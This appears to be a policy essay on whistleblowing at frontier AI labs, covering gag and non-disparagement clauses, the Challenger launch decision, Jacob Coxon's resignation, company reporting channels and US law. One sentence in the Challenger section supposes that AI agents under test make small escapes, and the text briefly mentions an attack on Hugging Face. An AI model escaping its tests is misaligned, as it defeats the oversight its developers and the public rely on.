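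Some disclosures are harmful in themselves. A competitor could profit from a trade secret, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might let someone repeat the process. A worker who misjudges the danger can't undo a public post. But the danger depends heavily on the audience. A regulator can receive technical details in confidence, and a journalist can report that a lab skipped a biological test without publishing the test's questions. The risk of harm is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing information than against reporting it to an authority.

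Another worry is that if careful people refuse a task, the company will give it to people who care less, which might make the product more dangerous. Companies make a similar argument about their rivals, and many of their staff accept it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that researchers who see the hazards clearly keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

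One argument against refusing work is that someone else will do it anyway, and sometimes this is true. If the task is routine, a colleague could take it over the same afternoon. But for specialised work the company might need months to find someone, and a delay may be all that the refuser wanted. The argument is also too convenient for people who would rather stay. If a hundred researchers all use it to justify staying, nobody finds out whether the company could have replaced them.

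The objection to letting engineers refuse defence work is that an elected government should decide what its armed forces need. But a government's right to buy a system doesn't oblige any particular engineer to build it, and the government still gets the system if one engineer asks for a transfer. The objection is harder to answer if the staff of the only three companies capable of the work all refuse, because they have then in effect made defence policy.

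Finally, people can present office politics as a safety concern. A team that wants more chips has a reason to describe its budget as a safety issue. An employee who expects to lose her job might file a report so that she can later call her dismissal retaliation. Managers can't solve this by judging motives, because a resentful employee may still be right. They have to investigate the claims, and the more of them are bad, the more time this wastes.

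### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have some evidence on how many whistleblower reports are bad, mostly from fraud and workplace safety. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports and workplace safety 8.1%. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although Congress had made the hotlines compulsory because of accounting scandals.

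Even so, companies that received more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer serious lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that, in a 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in settlements. This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a company whose managers listen probably gets more reports and also breaks fewer laws.

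Paying whistleblowers might attract more bad claims. Under the False Claims Act, an American can sue on the government's behalf over a fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. It used three appeals-court rulings that had made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country but not others.

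After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined a slightly larger share of them, and settlements became slightly more common. Whistleblowers did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. The extra lawsuits therefore seem to have been at least as good as the others, which is evidence against the fear that rewards mainly attract opportunists.

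Dey and colleagues also found that, by the whistleblowers' own accounts in court documents, employers fired them in more than a third of cases and took no action against them in only 21%. Employers opened an internal investigation in just 6%. An earlier study by Dyck and colleagues found a more extreme figure, but it covered only 17 named employees, 82% of whom said they had been dismissed, forced to resign or given significantly different duties.

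In the long run, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3% to 8.6%) lower than that of similar colleagues. This is a rough estimate, because Dey and colleagues used the median income of the neighbourhoods where people lived. The expected reward of about $140,000 more than covered the loss. An AI engineer who forfeited $1.25 million in unvested equity would need a far larger reward, and she could claim one under the False Claims Act only if the company had also defrauded the government.

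Fear of losing a job probably keeps many people quiet. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce a worker's financial loss from being fired. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely. An abstract for a talk on the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. If that is right, fear of dismissal prevents about a quarter of the complaints employees would otherwise make.

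Real laws don't prevent all such dismissals. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect on who exposed fraud. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim rewards because the frauds involve public money, compared with 14% in other industries.

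Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that were newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with others that already faced it under state laws. They didn't observe frauds directly, but estimated the likelihood of fraud with a score based on signs of manipulation in a company's accounts. That likelihood fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

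All this evidence concerns conduct that broke, or allegedly broke, an existing rule. Reward schemes pay whistleblowers a share of a penalty or settlement, so they offer nothing to a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless.

Aviation has a reporting system that fits her situation better. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report incidents and hazards, whether or not anybody broke a rule. NASA analysts remove identifying details, add reports to a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. Pilots who report within ten days generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional breach, provided it involved no crime or accident. They also don't have to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. The system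 has collected around two million reports, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

People's identities would be harder to protect in an AI version of the pilots' reporting system. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps twenty people know the result of a particular test on an unreleased model. If analysts removed every detail that could identify an engineer, they might remove the description of the danger she was trying to report. Pilots also often report their own mistakes, or hazards that their airline would be glad to fix, while an AI engineer may be reporting a decision that her employer wants to keep.

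### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had tried to stop the launch the night before. Investigators later reconstructed what happened, so the case shows in unusual detail how an organisation can overrule its own experts.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings, but the joint was badly designed. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that Thiokol had rejected the implications of early tests and that NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable. Managers at both eventually treated the problem as an acceptable risk.

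Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, and found that a large amount of hot gas had blown past the seals. In *Telecon Meeting*, he recalled that this memory drove him to act when forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F (-8°C) before Challenger's launch. He and his colleagues persuaded Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, to recommend against launching below 53°F (12°C). They then presented their case to NASA managers by teleconference.

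NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, with some grounds. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold weather. Thiokol's team asked for a short break. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the company's senior managers then reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund changed his vote under pressure from both NASA and his own management. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project and was at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, and his boss signed instead.

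The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the initial advice against launching below 53°F, or that the engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed their minds. The Presidential Commission thought the officials would have been highly unlikely to go ahead if they had known all the facts. McDonald discovered at the launch site that a NASA manager hadn't passed on the engineers' concerns, and later told the Commission about the teleconference.

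*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, notes that the Commission blamed the accident mainly on poor communication and management there. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually got used to damaged seals, because each safe landing made the damage look more normal. If she was right, senior officials could have dismissed the message for the same reason even if it had reached them. An AI company could similarly get used to small escapes by the agents it is testing.

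McDonald's refusal to sign didn't stop the launch, because somebody else could sign. The engineer in the skipped-test example would face the same problem unless her reasons reached the person making the final decision. Like the Thiokol engineers, she might also be objecting to something dangerous but legal.

But the Thiokol engineers had a clearer case than many AI testers have. Boisjoly could name the part that might fail and the conditions that made failure likely. McDonald could point out that NASA was asking to fly the boosters outside the temperatures they were qualified for. An AI tester may suspect that a model would help a novice make a weapon, while her colleagues disagree about how to measure this or how much help is too much. Even if months pass after the release with no visible harm, she won't know whether she was wrong. If any such suspicion could stop a launch, a company might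 never release anything. It's much easier to justify requiring the person who decides to hear the objection and answer it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unlike the Thiokol engineers, who objected to one launch from inside their organisation, Coxon quit in protest at the direction of the whole industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself.

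Coxon wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff speak more frankly about this in private. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that rival labs agree on a slower pace. He also thought a temporary ban on some improvements to AI might be necessary.

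He didn't reveal a skipped test or accuse anyone of a specific breach of the law. As Stanciuc noted, he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but not fake. He disclosed little that a regulator could investigate, so any influence he had came from who he was and how many people read him.

Coxon had already left one AI company more quietly. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but decided that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, a problem he couldn't solve by moving to a more careful competitor.

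The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statement was arguably more striking than the resignation, because he was still employed to work on the problem he was describing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

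The political reaction was wider than it had been to earlier warnings from AI staff. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* listed several Democratic senators and fewer Republicans among those who responded. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of the House on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks.

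But much of this activity had begun before Coxon resigned. In July, members of the House had introduced the Frontier Act and a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his plan to ban superintelligence. Two other members announced a bill on AI agents the day after Coxon's posts, but they cited the attack on Hugging Face as their reason. Coxon may have made more politicians willing to speak up, but the attack had already given them a reason to legislate.

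On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Of the new laws, it came closest in time to Coxon's posts, but the legislature had almost certainly passed it before he posted anything, so he deserves little credit for it.

Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but the summer's security incidents had already given Amodei good reason to write it.

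President Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before breaking until after the midterm elections, and the federal bills were still pending.

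## Company contracts and internal reporting channels

Jacob Coxon criticised two former employers in public without revealing anything confidential, so a non-disclosure agreement would not have given either company much of a case against him, but a ban on criticism would have. Anthropic had promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such bans to stop staff raising safety concerns. OpenAI had dropped them from its standard exit papers a few months earlier, after a scandal. At Google DeepMind, some researchers discovered in October 2026 that they had signed a lifelong ban.

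### What the contracts forbid

At a frontier developer, a non-disclosure agreement usually covers training methods, internal messages, product plans and the test results of unreleased models. It doesn't cover public facts or the employee's opinions. The engineer in the skipped-test example could therefore say publicly that AI labs test their models too little, but not that her own lab is about to launch a model with its biological weapons test unfinished, because she knows this only through her job.

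A non-disparagement clause would stop her from making the first statement too, at least if she named her employer. A former employee bound by both terms could only praise the company or keep quiet. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, but a non-disparagement clause can forbid even true statements.

An employee who isn't bound by a non-disparagement clause can criticise her company publicly, but she still can't share her evidence. OpenAI let Tomek Korbak criticise it publicly, then dismissed him and two colleagues under its rules on sensitive information. One of the colleagues, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property,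 which he denies. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to information handled "outside established company procedures".

A company that writes those procedures can decide which outsiders its staff may talk to, and about what. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI itself decided to let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

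To enforce either term in court, a company has to prove a breach and usually has to show what the breach cost it, and the lawsuit draws attention to the criticism. Tying the term to equity avoids most of this. If the contract lets the company cancel a critic's vested shares, it can do so without going to court, and the critic has to sue to get them back. An engineer with $2 million in vested shares could lose them all over a post for which a court might have awarded the company no damages.

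### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had contracts of this kind until May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed them in Vox on 17 May, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left.

When OpenAI employees accepted their equity, then issued as units that gave them a share of future profits, they agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or forfeit the units. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so even someone who read the document closely could have thought this harmless. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees was much longer, and also included terms on confidentiality, arbitration, poaching staff, interference with the company's business, and disparagement.

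According to Piper's report, as quoted by Willison, the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

Some of the wording was hard to interpret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, at first treated the interference clause as a general ban on harming OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post was amended to say he might be right. Departing employees often had to decide quickly what such a clause meant, with their equity at stake. In a second report, on 22 May, Piper described cases in which OpenAI had given people seven days to sign.

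Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity because OpenAI changed its policy, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. Few people would take that risk to stay free to make statements they might never want to make.

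Altman apologised on 18 May. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper's second report made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. According to Business Insider, it included papers dated April 2023 and signed by Altman that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it almost unlimited power to take equity back. Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had also signed documents with such terms. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the relevant passage, since chief executives sign a lot of incorporation papers. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, which was before Piper's first report, and he took the blame for the delay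 in fixing it.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering most past employees. The exception may matter more than its size suggests, because people usually get a mutual clause by negotiating, and those best placed to negotiate with OpenAI were senior staff, who also knew the most.

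After the release, one former employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* realised that he was free to criticise OpenAI, but that the secrecy term might still forbid him to mention that he had ever been bound. He said nothing publicly until he had emailed the human resources department and received permission, which others may never have sought. OpenAI's promise not to cancel anyone's units also didn't guarantee a chance to sell them, since its documents let it decide who took part in the sales it organised.

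Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024, one of its co-founders said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, even if the agreement was confidential.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's ban on criticism came at the end of the job, when departing employees at least knew what they might want to say. DeepMind's ban came much earlier in employment. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, accepted it in a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. People taking a new job have little reason to fight such a term because they haven't yet seen anything to object to.

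Kirsch raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed. He left the following month over Google's military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he published the clause on X on 21 October, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures. The same day, the BBC broadcast an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had also resigned over military contracts and knowingly ignored the clause to speak.

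Some of her former colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same term. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, and The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees. Kirsch said staff were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because of their contracts (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google replied that it had dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. But Kirsch had already tried an internal route, and Google began to make concessions only after he and Liguori went public.

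On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against former employees. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement ended when they left. NDTV reported that the spokesperson also said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

These concessions helped people to different degrees. New hires can criticise Google once they have left. Current and former employees still have a clause against this in their contracts, and only the executive's word that Google won't enforce it once they have left. The concessions don't let anyone criticise Google while they work there. Google could change its mind about enforcement, perhaps under different executives or in response to a particularly damaging critic. This is why staff asked for an amendment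 to their existing contracts, which would bind the company.

Google may be preparing to amend existing contracts retroactively. Steinhorn (2026) reported this on 1 December in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* and credited Liguori's campaign, but she didn't quote an announcement or give a date for the change. The lifetime ban stays in a worker's contract until she has a signed amendment. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no such restrictive clause at any other frontier lab. If so, DeepMind is now roughly where OpenAI was in May 2024, except that nobody has reported a threat to its researchers' vested shares.

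British law limits the clause, because section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section doesn't cover other criticism, such as Liguori's objection to lawful military contracts.

### What American law takes out of these contracts

American law has no general rule against silencing employees. Instead, several statutes and regulations override contracts for particular recipients or particular subjects.

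The best-known rule limiting such contracts is Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone was silenced. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no witness whom the form had kept from contacting it.

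Two cases from 2023 resemble OpenAI's more closely. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had withheld departing employees' deferred pay until they declared that they hadn't complained to any government agency. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that required departing employees to give up any whistleblower reward. Monolith was privately held, so the rule also applies to AI labs that aren't publicly traded.

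In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the agreements. A complaint asks the SEC to investigate, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the rule. But if the agreements contained what the whistleblowers described, they look a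 lot like the ones Monolith and D. E. Shaw paid penalties over.

Rule 21F-17 helps the engineer in the skipped-test example only if the unfinished test is also a securities matter. It might be, because even a private lab sells shares to investors. If the lab told them that it completes every promised test before launch, she could report to the SEC that it had misled them. If it told them nothing about testing, her information probably has nothing to do with securities law. The rule also doesn't protect her if she talks to a journalist or another regulator.

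Her second source of help is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), people have immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, or in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. She could therefore send the test records in confidence to California's attorney general if she suspected that the launch was illegal.

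Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in any contract about confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee for taking trade secrets, but it can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees.

The immunity covers only disclosures about suspected breaches of law, so a researcher who thinks a lawful launch is reckless can't rely on it. It doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. It limits liability under trade secret law but doesn't mention dismissal, so the company can still fire an employee who uses it unless another law prevents that. She may also have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 federal case in Massachusetts, an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because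 the facts didn't yet show what he had taken and what he meant to do with it. An engineer who takes only the records that show the skipped test is much safer than one who downloads a whole folder.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also restricts exit agreements. Under its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, employers can't use them to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The act grew out of disputes about harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that a worker has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause must include a notice that workers can still disclose such conduct. Employers must also tell departing workers that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would generally have met that minimum, which suggests that the minimum gives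 workers little time to understand a contract worth millions of dollars.

Unlike the SEC's rule, the California act isn't limited to reports to one agency, so in principle it could protect a public statement. But it still lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. The engineer's right to speak then depends on whether skipping the test was unlawful, which the lab may dispute.

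### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the lifetime ban couldn't be enforced, its purpose was basically to intimidate people. Google may not have intended this, since companies often reuse old contracts without much thought, but the effect on the employee is similar either way.

Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the company will successfully cancel it if she speaks out. Speaking out would cost her an expected $100,000, plus any legal fees, and bring her no financial gain, while the public would benefit. If she is cautious about money, as most people are when most of their savings are in one asset, even a 1% chance could keep her quiet.

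She is also likely to overestimate the chance, because the clause is in plain English and the agreement doesn't mention the law that voids it. She would need a lawyer to tell her the clause is void, and if the agreement is secret, she may hesitate to show it to one. She can't easily learn from others either. If nobody breaks the clause, no court rules on it, and a former colleague who has taken legal advice may think she isn't allowed to share it.

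OpenAI's experience suggests that a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. Altman says the company never took back any vested equity, yet hardly any former employees were talking until Piper's report. The main weakness of Google's assurance that it won't enforce its clause is that the clause can still deter people. The assurance lowers the risk, but a careful person would still want the clause removed.

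The legal limits partly correct this if employees know about them. An employee will be less afraid if her contract states clearly, next to the ban, that she may report suspected breaches of law to any authority than if she has to look that up herself.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, and two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

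1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and won't punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators, and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
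4. It won't retaliate against current and former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle is fairly easy for a company to accept, because the company can still protect its secrets and only gives up control over opinions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved most of the way towards it. Google DeepMind hasn't, as long as its existing contracts remain in force.

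The fourth principle is much harder because a company would have to accept that an employee may sometimes publish its confidential information, and somebody would have to decide when the other processes had failed. The principle would be worthless if the company made that decision, but if the employee did, one researcher who disliked the answer she got could publish the company's test methods. The letter dealt with part of this problem by accepting that workers should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. The fourth principle therefore depends heavily on the second. If an independent body could receive technical details in confidence and give an expert opinion, publication would be the only option in far fewer cases.

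### What the companies' own policies offer

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. Anthropic included its main commitments in that month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Google and Meta rely on general codes of conduct, which also cover topics such as bribery and harassment. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI, now SpaceXAI, issued in August 2025 covers whistleblowing very briefly.

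| Company | Who can report, and to whom | Anonymity | Beyond management | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, to managers, internal departments or a hotline called the Integrity Line | Yes, through the hotline | Government agencies | Banned |
| Anthropic | Staff, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, about breaches of the scaling policy | Yes | One or more directors, if the report concerns the officer | Commitment to a policy that protects reporters |
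| Google DeepMind | Google employees, to managers, human resources or a compliance helpline | Yes, through the helpline | Government agencies, for suspected breaches of law | Banned |
| Meta | Meta staff, to managers, internal departments or a reporting line | Yes, where local law allows | Government agencies | Banned |
| xAI | Employees | Not specified | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | General reference to whistleblower protections |

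The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entries come from documents that predate California's frontier AI law. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, so these companies may now offer more than the table shows.

The policies look similar, and the engineer in the skipped-test example could report under most of them. Anthropic's fits her case best because it covers breaches of the company's own safety policy, so she wouldn't need to argue that anyone broke the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise lets any employee report a breach of the framework through the Raising Concerns Policy. At Google or Meta, she would use a system built mainly for ordinary misconduct, and the person who opened her report might never have seen a test for biological weapons risks.

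A direct route to the board is rarer. Anthropic promises one only when the complaint is about the officer who would otherwise receive it. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, so federal law requires their boards' audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. An engineer can't count on using that channel to tell the directors about an unfinished safety test.

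The outside recipients in the table are all government agencies. None of these documents gives employees a standing right to take confidential details to an independent technical organisation, although the second principle in the "Right to Warn" letter included one. This gap mattered in the OpenAI dismissals, where the dispute was partly about what staff were allowed to tell outside researchers. A written rule would have protected both the company's secrets and its staff.

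An anonymous hotline may not hide who made a report, because so few people know about any one test. An AI version of the pilots' reporting system would have the same weakness. A ban on retaliation in a company policy leaves the company to judge its own conduct. American employers often state that their policies don't form a contract, and a dismissed worker may then be unable to enforce the ban.

### The campaign to publish the policies

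Outsiders can't assess a whistleblowing policy that a company keeps private. In summer 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. It asked frontier developers to publish their full whistleblowing policies first, and then evidence of how well they work, such as the number of reports and what happened to them. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full policy. OpenAI had done so after the publicity about its exit agreements.

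The request for evidence is the more valuable of the two, because nearly every large company bans retaliation in writing, and readers can learn little from the wording about what happens to people who complain. The figures would need careful interpretation, though. Stubben and Welch studied hotlines at listed American companies and found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer fines and lawsuits. A lab that announced only three safety reports in a year might have very few problems, or its employees might not trust the channel.

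Asking the staff would help to tell these apart, but most of the evidence about their views comes from people who chose to speak. The "Right to Warn" letter, signed by thirteen people, said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people from speaking up. Dozens of DeepMind employees discussed their contracts online, and two talked to a reporter. These people are probably more worried than their colleagues, although the most frightened may not have spoken. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher OpenAI dismissed in October, said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Even if her guess is right, the petition doesn't show what the rest think, or whether they would use a hotline.

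A useful survey would sample staff from every team at several labs, hide their answers from their employers, and report how many people declined to take part. It would also ask staff whether they know how to report a danger, and whether they have ever decided not to report one, and why.

### Help from outside the company

For most workers, the safest person to talk to first is their own lawyer. What a worker tells a lawyer to get legal advice is generally privileged, and section 1833(b) expressly protects a confidential disclosure to a lawyer if its purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The company's lawyers are not a substitute, because they represent the company. Her own lawyer can tell her which parts of her contract are void, which authority could act on her information, and which documents she should leave where they are.

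Several nonprofits help people who can't afford legal advice or don't know whom to ask. The Government Accountability Project, the National Whistleblower Center, The Signals Network and Psst.org were among the 22 groups that endorsed Grassley's whistleblower bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Government Accountability Project has represented whistleblowers since the 1970s. The Signals Network can help with legal costs, safety and psychological support. Psst.org lets insiders leave information in an encrypted store and looks for others with the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This suits AI company employees quite well, since a tester and a manager may each know only part of what went wrong. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free legal advice line for whistleblowers.

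The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers a service, Third Opinion, for workers who aren't sure whether their concern is serious. A worker can anonymously ask independent experts a question, worded to reveal nothing confidential. For example, she might ask whether it is normal to release a model before completing a certain type of biological test. The answer could reassure her or give her a better argument to take to her manager.

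She has to be careful how she contacts these groups. An employer can usually monitor the laptops and accounts it provides, and OpenAI's investigators asked to see its researchers' personal phones. A helper who isn't a lawyer may be unable to keep her messages out of a later court case, and 1833(b) doesn't cover a trade secret she sends to such a helper. She can describe her situation to a support group in general terms, but she should share the test results only with her lawyer or the authorities.

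## United States federal law and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

An engineer who takes test results to a federal agency may be immune from a trade secrets lawsuit, but her employer can still dismiss her unless another law forbids it. No federal statute protects every private employee who reports a danger to the public. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry or subject at a time, often after a disaster or scandal, and the Labor Department now enforces more than twenty of them. One protects airline mechanics who report unsafe repairs and another protects nuclear technicians who report breaches of reactor rules, but neither covers people who test AI models.

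The general workplace safety law doesn't help her much either. It protects complaints about hazards to workers, while a model that can help make a biological weapon mainly endangers people outside the lab. It also gives a dismissed worker only 30 days to complain, and lets the Labor Department decide whether to sue.

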